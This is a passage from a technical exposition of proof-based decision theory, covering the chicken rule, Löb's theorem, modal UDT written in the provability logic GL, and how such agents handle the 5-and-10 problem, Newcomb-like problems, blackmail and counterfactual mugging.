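The rule looks like an arbitrary addition, and commenters on Slepnev's post tried to replace it. One proposed that the agent ignore any action S proves it won't take, and choose the best of the rest. The reply was that if S proved such an agent would take a particular action, S would also prove that it wouldn't take any of the others. The agent would then take that action because of the proof, without comparing payoffs.

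Leaving the rule out can be worse. Suppose an agent searches for provable lower bounds of the form "A() = a implies U() ≥ u", takes the action with the highest bound, and returns an error if there is no highest bound. If S proves that the agent returns an error, then S proves A() ≠ a for every action a, and so proves every bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent returns an error. S can prove this argument, so it proves that if "the agent returns an error" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves that the agent returns an error. The agent therefore fails in every universe.

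*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that the oracle confirms S proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The universe is transparent, meaning that S proves the true payoff of every action, and the payoff depends only on the action.

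Suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem, the first payoff the agent asks about is 0 for taking the 10 dollars and 5 for taking the 5 dollars.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. PA then proves every conditional that starts with "if the agent takes the 10". The agent's first question about the 10 gets a yes, so it records 0.
2. For the 5, it records 5, because PA proves this payoff and the agent asks about it first.
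3. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. PA can prove this from the code, so it proves that if "the agent does not take the 10" is provable, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. The agent really does record 0 for the 10, and it takes the 5.

The argument depends on the agent's knowledge of the order in which it asks its questions. Without that knowledge, PA could prove that a misleading proof exists but not that the agent would act on it. Benson-Tilsen points out that PA cannot always prove that the agent would act on it, because PA could then prove in the same way that the agent takes the 10, which would be a contradiction.

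He worked out what such an agent does for any number of actions. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it checks, since proofs of two different payoffs would together prove that it doesn't take the action, which makes every payoff provable. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the payoffs it checks first, and can be calculated in one pass through the actions.

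The agent is safe if it first asks, for every action, whether the payoff is infinite. If PA refuted some action, the agent would record an infinite payoff for it and then take an action with that recorded payoff. PA would have refuted the action taken too, so PA would be unsound. This is another form of the chicken rule. If there is a largest possible payoff, the agent can ask about that instead.

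Benson-Tilsen also showed that no other order of questions guarantees the best payoff. Suppose that payoffs have no upper limit and that the agent's first questions are about finite numbers. Let A be the action whose first question has the lowest number, say 100, and assume there are no ties. If another action pays 200, the argument from the 5-and-10 problem shows that the agent never takes A, even if A would pay a million.

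### Beyond a fixed search order

The 2014 result compares agents that differ only in the order of their questions. Benson-Tilsen later posted a more general result, which he said made the report obsolete. The new result covers any algorithm that learns about the universe only by asking the oracle whether PA proves that a given action leads to a given payoff, provided the algorithm halts on every pattern of answers it could receive. The universe must still be transparent, so the oracle confirms one payoff for each action, or all of them if PA proves that the agent doesn't take that action.

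The basic argument is short. Suppose the agent would not take some action even if PA proved that it would not. PA can prove this about the agent, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the action. If the action carries a large reward, the agent misses it. The full proof has to allow for PA refuting several actions at once, and it provides a way to calculate what any such agent does:

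1. Assume that PA refutes every action, and work out what the agent would do given the oracle's answers in that case.
2. Replace the answers about that action with its true payoff, and work out what the agent would do now.
3. Repeat until the agent chooses an action whose true payoff is already in place. This is the action it really takes, and PA refutes every action whose true payoff is still missing.

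An agent that applies the chicken rule only to the 5 dollars in the 5-and-10 problem takes the 5, and PA refutes taking the 10. If PA refuted both actions, the agent would take the 5, so the true payoff of the 5 enters the calculation. If PA refuted only the 10, the agent would ignore the 10 and take the 5 again, so the calculation stops. An agent that applies the rule to both actions would instead take the 10 at this second step. The true payoff of the 10 then enters the calculation, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10.

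The first agent's choice doesn't depend on what the 10-dollar action pays, so it would still take the 5 dollars if that action paid a million. The same change defeats any agent whose calculation stops before it includes every true payoff. An agent that does best in every universe that simply assigns payoffs to actions must therefore take any action that PA proves it won't take, and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff. Such agents can differ only in the order in which they check the actions, and this order can depend on the payoffs of actions already checked.

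Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that the requirement to halt might be too strict. An agent could do well even if it failed to halt on patterns of answers that never occur, and he did not know whether such an agent could avoid the rule. Transparency is a more serious restriction because it excludes most multi-agent situations. If another agent also consults a provability oracle, PA cannot rule out that this oracle answers yes to everything, as it would if PA were inconsistent. PA therefore often cannot prove what the other agent does, or what payoff follows.

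### Objections and gaps

Benson-Tilsen called the rule "not a wholly satisfactory solution" even though he had shown it was necessary. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also thought it unclear whether an agent with this rule would keep it if it could edit its own source code. He took his results as some evidence that an agent able to learn every consequence of its theory may need such a rule, and as a reason to study agents without this ability.

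Slepnev's agent also has no answer when S proves no payoff for some action. In that case, he wrote, it should "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He hoped the universes in which it doesn't give up would roughly match the fair problems, where the payoff depends only on the action, but he had no strong argument for this. A commenter asked about problems in which the payoff also depends on the time or memory used to decide. The model doesn't cover these, and Slepnev welcomed work on them.

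One commenter suggested treating an unprovable payoff as 0, so that the agent could still choose an action with a positive provable payoff. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal. Unprovable payoffs often arise in games between players with different payoffs, and he didn't want to suggest that he had a good solution for those.

S may also be able to prove a lower bound on a payoff but not its exact value. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) describes an agent that searches for such bounds up to a time limit. If S is sound, the agent receives at least the bound it proved for the action it takes. Given enough time, it proves that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000, so it takes one box. Slepnev thought this was mostly right, but pointed out that the oracle had been introduced to remove arbitrary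 time limits.

The largest gap was in games between different agents. A commenter asked what Slepnev's agent would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates only if S proves that both players act alike. Slepnev gave an eight-step argument that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect, but withdrew it when the commenter found a mistake. For games with unequal payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all".

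## Writing the agent in provability logic

Slepnev and his commenters worked out by hand what the oracle agent does, one universe at a time, and they made some mistakes. The agent uses its oracle only to ask what PA proves, so it can be described in provability logic, the logic of "PA proves that", which is far simpler than PA itself. Slepnev later rewrote the agent in this logic, and Fallenstein turned the idea into a general method. Once both the agent and its universe are written as formulas, a short calculation gives the agent's action.

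### The rules of the logic

The logic is GL, short for Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of variables such as p and q, which stand for sentences, the signs ⊤ for "true" and ⊥, the connectives of ordinary logic, and the box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, GL has three kinds of axiom:

- every tautology, meaning every formula that the connectives alone make true, such as p → p;
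- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which the proof of Löb's theorem already used;
- □(□A → A) → □A.

It also has two rules. From A and A → B, one may infer B, and if A is a theorem, so is □A.

The third axiom is Löb's theorem in the form that PA can prove about itself. It also means □A → □□A doesn't need its own axiom. To see this, let B stand for "A and □A".

1. Suppose that A and □B are both true. Since B contains A, □A is true as well, and so B is true. Therefore A implies □B → B.
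2. By the second rule and the second axiom, □A then implies □(□B → B).
3. By the third axiom, □(□B → B) implies □B. Since B contains □A, this gives □□A.

GL does not have the axiom □A → A, because by Löb's theorem adding it would make every formula provable, ⊥ included.

Replacing each variable in a GL formula with a sentence of arithmetic, and each box with the PA formula for "has a proof in PA", turns the formula into a statement of arithmetic. If GL proves a formula, PA proves every statement obtained from it in this way. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse, that if PA proves every such statement, GL proves the formula. GL therefore proves every general principle about provability in PA that PA can prove and a GL formula can express. This is useful because a computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although no computer can decide in general whether PA proves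 a given sentence.

### Equations with the unknown inside a box

A proof-based agent's definition is circular because the agent's action depends on what PA proves about that action. In GL, this circular definition becomes an equation of the form p ↔ F(p), where F(p) is a formula containing p. Some equations of this form are unusable, either because no sentence solves them, as with p ↔ ¬p, or because every sentence does, as with p ↔ p.

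The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, states when such an equation works. A formula is modalized in p if every p in it is inside a box, and fully modalized if this is true of all its variables. If F is modalized in p, there is a formula without p that solves the equation, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent. This formula is the fixed point of F. Three simple cases recur throughout the subject:

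- p ↔ □p has the fixed point ⊤. A sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, by Löb's theorem.
- p ↔ ¬□p has the fixed point ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability, is equivalent to the consistency of PA.
- p ↔ □¬p has the fixed point □⊥. A sentence that asserts that PA refutes it is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA.

The theorem also covers several equations with several unknowns, and its proofs provide a procedure for computing the solutions.

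An agent is a program, however, and "A() = 1" is a long sentence of arithmetic about that program's run, not a formula of GL. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) extends the uniqueness of solutions to arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences of arithmetic solve the same modalized equation, it also proves that they are equivalent. So if we can show that "A() = 1" solves such an equation, we can solve the equation in GL and ignore the rest of the code.

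### From a program to a formula

Fallenstein's tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, writes the agent in provability logic for a universe with two actions and payoffs of 10 and 5. The agent only tries to get the 10.

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
    else:
        return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10":
        return 1
    if PA proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 10":
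        return 2
    return 2
```

Let a stand for "A() = 1" and u for "U() = 10". Both are sentences of arithmetic, because arithmetic can describe the runs of programs that consult an oracle.

1. The code of U() returns 10 exactly when A() returns 1, so PA proves u ↔ a.
2. The code of A() returns 1 exactly when the first question gets a yes, so PA proves a ↔ □(a → u).
3. Replacing u with a in the second equation gives a ↔ □(a → a), in which every a is inside the box.
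4. The formula ⊤ solves this equation. ⊤ → ⊤ is a tautology, so PA proves it, and PA can also prove that it does. GL therefore proves ⊤ ↔ □(⊤ → ⊤).
5. By uniqueness, PA proves that "A() = 1" is equivalent to ⊤. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

PA proves which action this agent takes, whereas S could not prove this about Slepnev's oracle agent. PA therefore refutes A() = 2, and so it also proves the spurious conditional "A() = 2 implies U() = 10". This does not affect the agent's choice, because the agent returns 1 before it would check that conditional.

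Slepnev had begun with the same formula, a ↔ □(a → o), and tried different outcomes o. If o is always true, the solution is ⊤. If o is the same as a, the equation is Fallenstein's, and the solution is again ⊤. If o is the opposite of a, then a → ¬a is equivalent to ¬a, and the equation becomes a ↔ □¬a. Its solution is □⊥, which is false if PA is consistent, so a is false and o is true. If o is always false, the equation is also a ↔ □¬a, but no choice can make o true. Whenever the choice can make the outcome true, a takes a value that does so.

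### Universes with a slot for the agent

Fallenstein then gave definitions for any finite number of actions and outcomes. A modal universe is a list of formulas U₁, …, Uₙ without variables, where GL proves that exactly one is true. Uᵢ means that outcome i happens. The list runs from the best outcome to the worst, and equally good outcomes count as one. A modal agent is a list A₁, …, Aₘ of the same kind, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.

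A decision problem, such as Newcomb's problem, is a universe with a slot for an agent. Its formulas P₁, …, Pₙ contain variables a₁, …, aₘ for the possible actions, and substituting an agent's formulas for these variables gives a particular universe. A decision theory, such as modal UDT, is an agent with a slot for a universe. Its formulas T₁, …, Tₘ contain variables u₁, …, uₙ for the outcomes.

Only the decision theory has to be fully modalized. The universe program can call A() and use the result, so its formulas may mention the agent's actions outside boxes, as u ↔ a does above. The agent can't run U(), but it can check whether PA proves a statement about U(), so its formulas may mention outcomes only inside boxes. Without this restriction, an agent could take action 1 exactly when it gets the worse outcome, in a universe that gives the worse outcome exactly when the agent takes action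 2. Combining the two formulas would give the contradiction a ↔ ¬a.

With the restriction, putting the formulas of any decision problem into the slots of any decision theory leaves every action variable inside a box. The fixed point theorem then gives a single solution for the agent's actions, and inserting it in the decision problem gives the outcome. So every modal decision theory takes a definite action in every modal decision problem. A decision problem may also mention the agent inside boxes, as when a predictor searches for proofs about the agent. Fallenstein singled out the provably extensional problems, in which GL proves that the outcome depends only on the action taken.

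A similar restriction appears in programming languages. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats formal proofs as programs, Löb's theorem becomes a theorem about code. Citing 2016 work by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, nLab's *Löb's theorem* concludes that a language cannot contain an interpreter for itself if the theorem holds in it and all its programs halt.

Barasz and colleagues use "modal agent" in a related sense for players of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their player X cooperates with an opponent Z exactly when a certain fully modalized formula is true. The formula may mention whether Z cooperates with X and whether Z cooperates with certain other modal agents of lower rank than X. Agents of rank 0 mention no other agents, so the definition isn't circular. Each player is part of the other's world, and neither runs the other, so the restriction to boxes applies to both. Barasz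 and colleagues also proved that what two such players do against each other depends only on their formulas, so two programs in different languages behave the same if they have the same formula.

### Modal UDT

Most of the later results concern modal UDT. This decision theory searches for an action that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second best, and so on.

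```
def UDT():
    for outcome in outcomes, from best to worst:
        for action in actions:
            if PA proves "UDT() = action implies U() = outcome":
                return action
    return default_action
```

Slepnev's original version first collected every provable conditional of this form, then took the action with the best outcome, breaking ties in favour of the action listed first. The double loop makes the same choice, because the first provable conditional it finds is the one the original would have chosen. Slepnev's oracle agent failed when S proved no payoff for some action, but modal UDT always returns an action, using the default if it finds no provable conditional.

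For two actions and two outcomes, the whole agent fits in one line. Let a mean that the agent takes action 1 and u that it gets the better outcome, and suppose that the default is action 2. Slepnev's formula is then

a ↔ □(a → u) ∨ (□(a → ¬u) ∧ ¬□(¬a → u)).

The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to the better outcome. It also takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to the worse outcome but doesn't prove that action 2 leads to the better one. Otherwise, it takes action 2.

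Larger cases work the same way. With m actions and n outcomes, the loop contains m × n yes-or-no questions. Fallenstein's method is to list every pattern of answers and work out by hand which action the program returns for each. The formula for action i is then true exactly when the actual answers match one of the patterns that lead to i. Three actions and three outcomes give 512 patterns, but the list is always finite, so the formula exists.

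The method requires a finite list of outcomes, since a formula has finite length. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that an outcome could also be an expected payoff, so the method can handle chance if all the probabilities are known. The commenter also proposed letting the agent reason about a probability distribution over all possible universe programs. That would leave infinitely many outcomes, so the agent would have to go back to searching for proofs within a time limit.

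### Evaluating by levels

Using a table to find out what modal UDT does in a given problem takes much less work than solving its equation for the fixed point and checking whether the result is true.

The table comes from the standard way of interpreting GL formulas. In a finite set of worlds, some of which can see others, □A is true in a world if A is true in every world it sees. No world sees itself, and each world also sees everything that the worlds it sees can see. Krister Segerberg showed in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true in all worlds of all such sets. A world's height is 0 if it sees nothing and otherwise one more than the greatest height among the worlds it sees. A world of height k sees at least one world of every smaller height and none of height k or more. A formula without variables therefore has the same value in all worlds of the same height, so one world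 per height is enough, and these heights are the levels of the table.

At level 0, every formula of the form □X is true because there are no lower levels to check. At level k, □X is true if X is true at every level from 0 to k − 1. The ordinary connectives work as usual within each level.

The formula □⊥ is true at level 0 and false at every later level, since ⊥ is false at level 0. Its negation, which expresses the consistency of PA, is false at level 0 and true afterwards. The equation p ↔ □p makes p true at level 0, hence true at level 1, and so on, which agrees with Löb's theorem. A modalized equation has only one solution because the value of p at each level depends only on values at lower levels.

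Level 0 is a situation where PA proves everything, including contradictions. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it is not. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a later tutorial on such tables, suggests another reading for games between programs. The highest level stands for the real situation, the one below it for one player's picture of the other, the next for the other player's picture within that picture, and so on down. The low levels look absurd but can't be ignored. For example, a player that cooperates only when a certain proof exists correctly defects against an opponent that always defects, but PA can't prove that it does, because every proof exists at level 0 and the player therefore cooperates there.

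The values in the table stop changing after finitely many levels. A formula □X starts out true and becomes permanently false once X has been false at a lower level, so each box can change only once. If no box changes value between two consecutive levels, none will change at any later level, and the calculation can stop.

If PA is sound, a formula's final value is its actual truth value. PA+n is PA plus a statement that is false below level n and true from level n on. If a formula is true from level n on, GL therefore proves that this statement implies the formula, so PA+n proves the formula. PA+n is sound if PA is, so the formula is true. If the final value is false, the same argument shows that the formula's negation is true.

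### The 5-and-10 problem in full

In the 5-and-10 problem, action 1 pays 5 dollars and action 2 pays 10. Suppose modal UDT considers action 1 first and has action 1 as its default, the least favourable arrangement. It first checks whether PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and then whether PA proves "A() = 2 implies U() = 10". If PA proves neither, it goes on to the payoff of 5.

| Level | Does PA prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 10"? | Does PA prove "A() = 2 implies U() = 10"? | Action | Payoff |
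|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | no | yes | 2 | 10 |
| 3 and above | no | yes | 2 | 10 |

At level 0 every boxed statement is true, so the answer to the first question is yes and the agent takes the 5 dollars. The payoff is 5, which makes "A() = 1 implies U() = 10" false at level 0.

At level 1, the first question is whether that conditional is true at level 0, and it isn't. The second conditional is true at level 0 because its "if" part is false there, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

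At level 2, the answer to each question is yes only if its conditional is true at both level 0 and level 1. The first conditional is true at level 1, where the agent doesn't take action 1, but false at level 0, so the answer is still no. The second is true at both levels, so the answer is yes. No box has changed since level 1, so the table is finished, and modal UDT takes the 10 dollars. It never uses its default action, because the answer to the second question is yes at every level.

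In the table, "the agent takes the 5" is true only at level 0, like □⊥. PA therefore proves the statement "the agent takes the 5 dollars if and only if PA is inconsistent." PA+1 proves that the agent takes the 10, but PA does not. In Fallenstein's example the better action came first, and PA alone proved that the agent takes it. Changing the order of the two actions changes what PA can prove, but the agent takes the 10 either way.

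### Where the chicken rule went

In the 5-and-10 problem, modal UDT first checks whether PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", and takes the 5 dollars if it does. Taking the 5 never pays 10, so this statement is equivalent to "A() ≠ 1". The agent therefore takes the 5 if PA proves that it won't, although modal UDT has no explicit rule to take an action that it can prove it won't take.

This happens in every problem, because the agent starts with the best outcome.

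1. Suppose that PA proves that the agent won't take some action a. PA then also proves that a leads to the best outcome, since the "if" part is false.
2. The agent asks about the best outcome first, so it gets a yes for a at the latest. It takes either a or an action that comes before a in the list.
3. It can't take a if PA is sound, because PA proved that it wouldn't.
4. If it takes an earlier action b, PA has proved that b leads to the best outcome. The agent does take b, so if PA is sound, it gets the best outcome.

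So if the agent gets anything less than the best outcome, PA refutes none of its actions and, as with the oracle agent, proves at most one outcome for each. Slepnev had written that spurious proofs never make this agent do worse than it could have. A commenter pointed out that such proofs may still exist, and that the accurate claim is that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious conditionals. Fallenstein's example, where PA refutes action 2 and the agent gets the 10, illustrates the first possibility.

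Benson-Tilsen's safe agent relies on the same device when it begins by checking the largest possible payoff for each action. Modal UDT always has a best outcome to check because its list of outcomes is finite. The explicit chicken rule gives the stronger guarantee that S refutes no action. This matters if we want to know what would have happened under each action, and not only what the agent gets.

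### A program that fills in the table

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that calculates what two modal agents do against each other, and they and their co-authors used it to check the results in *Robust Cooperation*. Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT, which they define in only a few lines of code: two nested loops, a test for provability and a default action.

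A setting ℓ makes the agent search for proofs in PA+ℓ instead of PA. In GL, "PA+1 proves X" becomes □(¬□⊥ → X), meaning PA proves that X holds if PA is consistent. A search in PA+1 therefore ignores level 0 of the table, and in general a search in PA+ℓ ignores all levels below ℓ. If the agent in the 5-and-10 problem searches in PA+1, it takes the $5 at levels 0 and 1 and the $10 from level 2 on, so its real choice is still the $10.

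Fallenstein said that they had written the code quickly, gave no guarantee that it was correct, and asked readers to check it. Fallenstein and Soares had worked out on a whiteboard what modal UDT does when the predictor in Newcomb's problem searches for a proof that the agent takes one box. In its first use, the program gave a different answer, that the agent takes its default action. The two rechecked their whiteboard proof and found a mistake, and the corrected proof agreed with the program.

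Patrick LaVictoire, also a coauthor of *Robust Cooperation*, said this kind of calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The table makes this plausible. Each level before the last must change the value of at least one box, so with N boxes in the agent and the decision problem together, at most N + 1 levels differ from each other. At each new level, the program only has to store which statements were false at some lower level. An agent with 10 actions and 10 outcomes has 100 boxes of its own, so the table is short, whereas Fallenstein's recipe would require listing 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers.

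Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and probably takes much more than polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the variables, which can have different values in different worlds of the same height. Once an agent is in a particular universe, its formulas have no variables left, so this difficulty does not arise. Some questions about a decision problem still need the general procedure. For example, showing that a problem is provably extensional requires proving a formula with variables for the actions of two arbitrary agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an automated prover for general GL formulas by Rajeev Goré and Kelly.

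Neither kind of program checks the step from code to formula. Someone still has to read the source code of A() and U() and show that PA proves the equations, as Fallenstein did in steps 1 and 2 of the two-action example.

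## Test problems in which the environment runs the agent

The 5-and-10 program calls the agent and looks up a payoff. Many standard decision theory puzzles need only a few more calls, one for each copy, prediction or choice. In the programs below, U() only calls the agent and doesn't search for proofs about it, as the predictors in some harder problems do.

PA can trace such a program for every value that A() might return, so it proves the payoff that the code assigns to each. If PA is sound, modal UDT gets the highest of these payoffs. Its search goes no lower than that payoff, and it can't stop at a higher one, because it would then take an action for which PA had proved the wrong payoff. The agent's choice is therefore the action to which the code assigns the largest payoff. Slepnev's oracle agent makes the same choices, apart from ties.

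### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate (C) and 1 if both defect (D). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Against an exact copy, the program is:

```
def U():
    mine = A()
    other = A()
    if mine == C and other == C:
        return 2
    if mine == C and other == D:
        return 0
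    if mine == D and other == C:
        return 3
    return 1
```

Both calls return the same value, so PA proves "A() = C implies U() = 2" and "A() = D implies U() = 1". The agent cooperates, as does UDT according to Soares and Fallenstein. The agent is acting in its own interest, since U() counts only its own payoff. A causal decision theorist holds the other player's choice fixed and defects, since defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whatever that choice is. Many decision theorists accept this reasoning even when the other player is a perfect copy.

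The agent's proof depends on the two calls returning the same value. If the other player is a copy written in different code, the proof only gets longer, as it does with the disguised predictor in Newcomb's problem, provided that PA can prove that the copy matches A(). But if the other player is a proof searcher whose length limit or default action differs from A()'s, PA might be unable to connect the two choices. In that case, PA can't derive any particular payoff from "A() = C", and modal UDT takes its default action.

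Unequal payoffs cause the same trouble, because the players then maximize the outputs of different programs. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev said he thought this was harder to handle than a difference in algorithms. Earlier, under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, he had argued that an algorithm that maximized its own payoff and worked in every game would also pick out a single correct solution to every bargaining problem. He thought the game theory literature made such a solution extremely unlikely.

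The agent can handle an opponent with different code if PA can prove what the opponent does, but it may still do badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, reasons that it will adapt to whatever they write, and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1. Against a copy of itself, it would write 5 and get 5, by the same kind of calculation as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could leave an agent worse off.

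### Choosing a whole mapping

The agent in these games has nothing to observe before it acts. Soares and Fallenstein introduce observations with a blackmail case. A researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million. The researcher is cautious, and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. In millions of dollars, the program is:

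```
def U():
    if A() == Pay:            # the researcher's prediction
        if A() == Pay:        # the agent's response to the virus
            return -100
        else:
            return -150
    else:
        return 0
```

PA proves that Pay leads to −100 and Refuse leads to 0, so the agent refuses and the researcher never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein state this verdict. Causal decision theory pays, because once the virus is out, losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million.

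In another case, an agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has copied its original code. A causal decision theorist sees no benefit in becoming an agent that refuses, because the rewrite has no causal effect on what the researcher's copy does. If the agent were certain that the copy would not rewrite itself, it would even pay 49 million to avoid the change.

In this program, A() returns an instruction for a situation that may never arise. A policy gives an instruction for every possible observation. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm is modal UDT with policies in place of actions. An agent with three possible observations and two actions has eight policies. The search doesn't use the agent's current observation, so every run of the agent finds the same policy. In each run, the agent then looks up its current observation in that policy and takes the listed action.

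Soares and Fallenstein argue that this method loses nothing, because the available policies always include responding to each observation as an agent that updates on it would. A policy chooser can therefore copy an updating agent whenever that is best, while an updating agent cannot always copy a policy chooser.

Standard game theorists reject some of the policies that this method selects. In the example on LessWrong's reference page, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her, and he steals something small anyway. Carrying out the threat would now only leave her worse off. Game theorists therefore call the threat irrational, because they require each step of a plan to be worth taking when it is taken. Under UDT, the threat can be rational if Bob is unlikely to steal from people who carry out their threats. So an agent that refuses blackmail on these grounds may also make threats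 of its own.

### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

Soares and Fallenstein do not work out the next two verdicts, but both follow from running the algorithm. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees what both boxes contain before it chooses. The predictor puts the million in the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A() now returns a policy, and policy[full] is the agent's action when the large box is full. As before, action 1 means taking one box.

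```
def U():
    policy = A()
    if policy[full] == 1:
        large_box, seen = 1000000, full
    else:
        large_box, seen = 0, empty
    if policy[seen] == 1:
        return large_box
    else:
        return large_box + 1000
```

There are two observations and two actions, so there are four policies.

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
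| take one | take one | full | 1,000,000 |
| take one | take both | full | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | empty | 0 |
| take both | take both | empty | 1,000 |

No policy yields 1,001,000. PA proves the four payoffs in the table, and the agent adopts whichever of the first two policies it considers first. Under either policy, it sees a full box and takes only that box, leaving the visible 1,000. The problem doesn't determine what the agent would do if it saw an empty box. If the predictor instead fills the box only for agents that would take one box whatever they saw, the second policy yields 1,000 and the agent must choose the first policy.

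Proof search goes wrong here if the agent updates by adding what it sees to its axioms and then follows the chicken rule. On seeing a full box, it adds "the large box is full". But the box is full only if the agent takes one box on seeing it full, so the enlarged theory proves that the agent won't take both. The chicken rule then immediately makes it take both. The predictor runs the same code, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. The agent sees a full box only in the predictor's run, where the added axiom is false.

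In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert with no money on them. The driver can tell whether the traveller would pay for the lift after reaching town, and gives the lift only if so. Say that being left behind is worth −1,000,000, getting the lift and paying is worth −100, and getting the lift without paying is worth 0.

```
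def U():
    if A() == Pay:            # the driver's prediction
        if A() == Pay:        # the traveller's choice in town
            return -100
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return -1000000
```

PA proves that Pay leads to −100 and Refuse leads to −1,000,000, so the agent pays. An agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse once it was in town, because the ride would be over, so the driver leaves it in the desert.

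This program differs from the blackmail program only in its numbers. In both, someone acts only after predicting that the agent will pay. The agent pays the driver because a reputation for paying gets it a ride, but it doesn't pay the blackmailer because the same reputation would get it a virus.

### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging is LessWrong's name for Dai's coin-toss game, in which the predictor gives 10,000 on tails only to an agent that would have paid 100 on heads.

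Soares and Fallenstein list chance as a weakness of proof-based UDT, because no proof can establish an outcome that depends on a coin. If the probabilities are known, though, U() can return the average payoff:

```
def U():
    if A() == Pay:
        heads, tails = -100, 10000
    else:
        heads, tails = 0, 0
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

PA proves that Pay leads to 4,950 and Refuse leads to 0, so the agent's policy is to pay. If the coin lands on heads, it hands over 100 and gets nothing back.

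Causal and evidential decision theory both refuse at that point. According to LessWrong's reference page, an evidential decision theorist would commit to paying if asked before the result was known. A causal decision theorist would commit only if asked before the predictor had scanned it, because after the scan its commitment can no longer affect the prediction.

Average losses also determine the choice when the observation is bad news, as in Soares and Fallenstein's "evidential blackmail". An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real demands 100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An evidential decision theory agent pays, because among agents that receive the demand, those that pay have no scandal. But paying loses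 100.2 million on average (99.6 million to the researcher and 0.6 million to scandals), while refusing loses 0.6 million. Modal UDT, given these averages, refuses.

### When the coin is a mathematical fact

In another version, the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for 100 if the 10,000th decimal digit is even. If the digit is odd, it gives 10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for 100.

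```
def U():
    if digit_of_pi(10000) % 2 == 0:
        return -100 if A() == Pay else 0
    else:
        return 10000 if A() == Pay else 0
```

PA can calculate the digit, so it proves that the first branch runs. It then proves that Pay leads to −100 and Refuse leads to 0, so the agent refuses. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the same contrast in general terms: an agent should pay if it cannot calculate the digit and refuse if it finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1.

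The agent is updateless about observations, so it keeps counting payoffs in situations it can see it is not in. With a real coin, U() averages over heads and tails, and seeing heads doesn't remove tails from the average. With the digit, there is nothing to average. PA proves that the digit is even, and the agent uses PA to evaluate every policy, so it never treats the digit as uncertain, even before observing it. A commenter on Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* explained that you can learn from an observation which of several existing situations you are in, and from a mathematical fact that one of them doesn't exist.

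Rewriting U() to average an even world and an odd world would make the agent pay, but someone has to choose the weights. In the discussion of *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, a commenter treated the problem with a physical coin as two programs that the agent cares about equally "by fiat". The post's author replied that this is fine if the problem specifies equal weights, but that otherwise nobody knows where they come from.

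In the post's own example, whether the agent should pay depends on the weights. The predictor calculates the first digit of 2 to the power 65,536, which is 2. Because the digit is even, it asks the agent for 10. If the digit had been odd, it would have given 9 to an agent that would pay when the digit is even. With equal weights, paying loses 0.50 on average. But in many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. This pattern, called Benford's law, gives an even first digit a probability of only 39.11%. Paying then gains about 1.57 on average, and the author concludes that the agent should pay. To reach this conclusion, the agent has to set aside its knowledge of the digit and use the probability it would otherwise have given to an even one.

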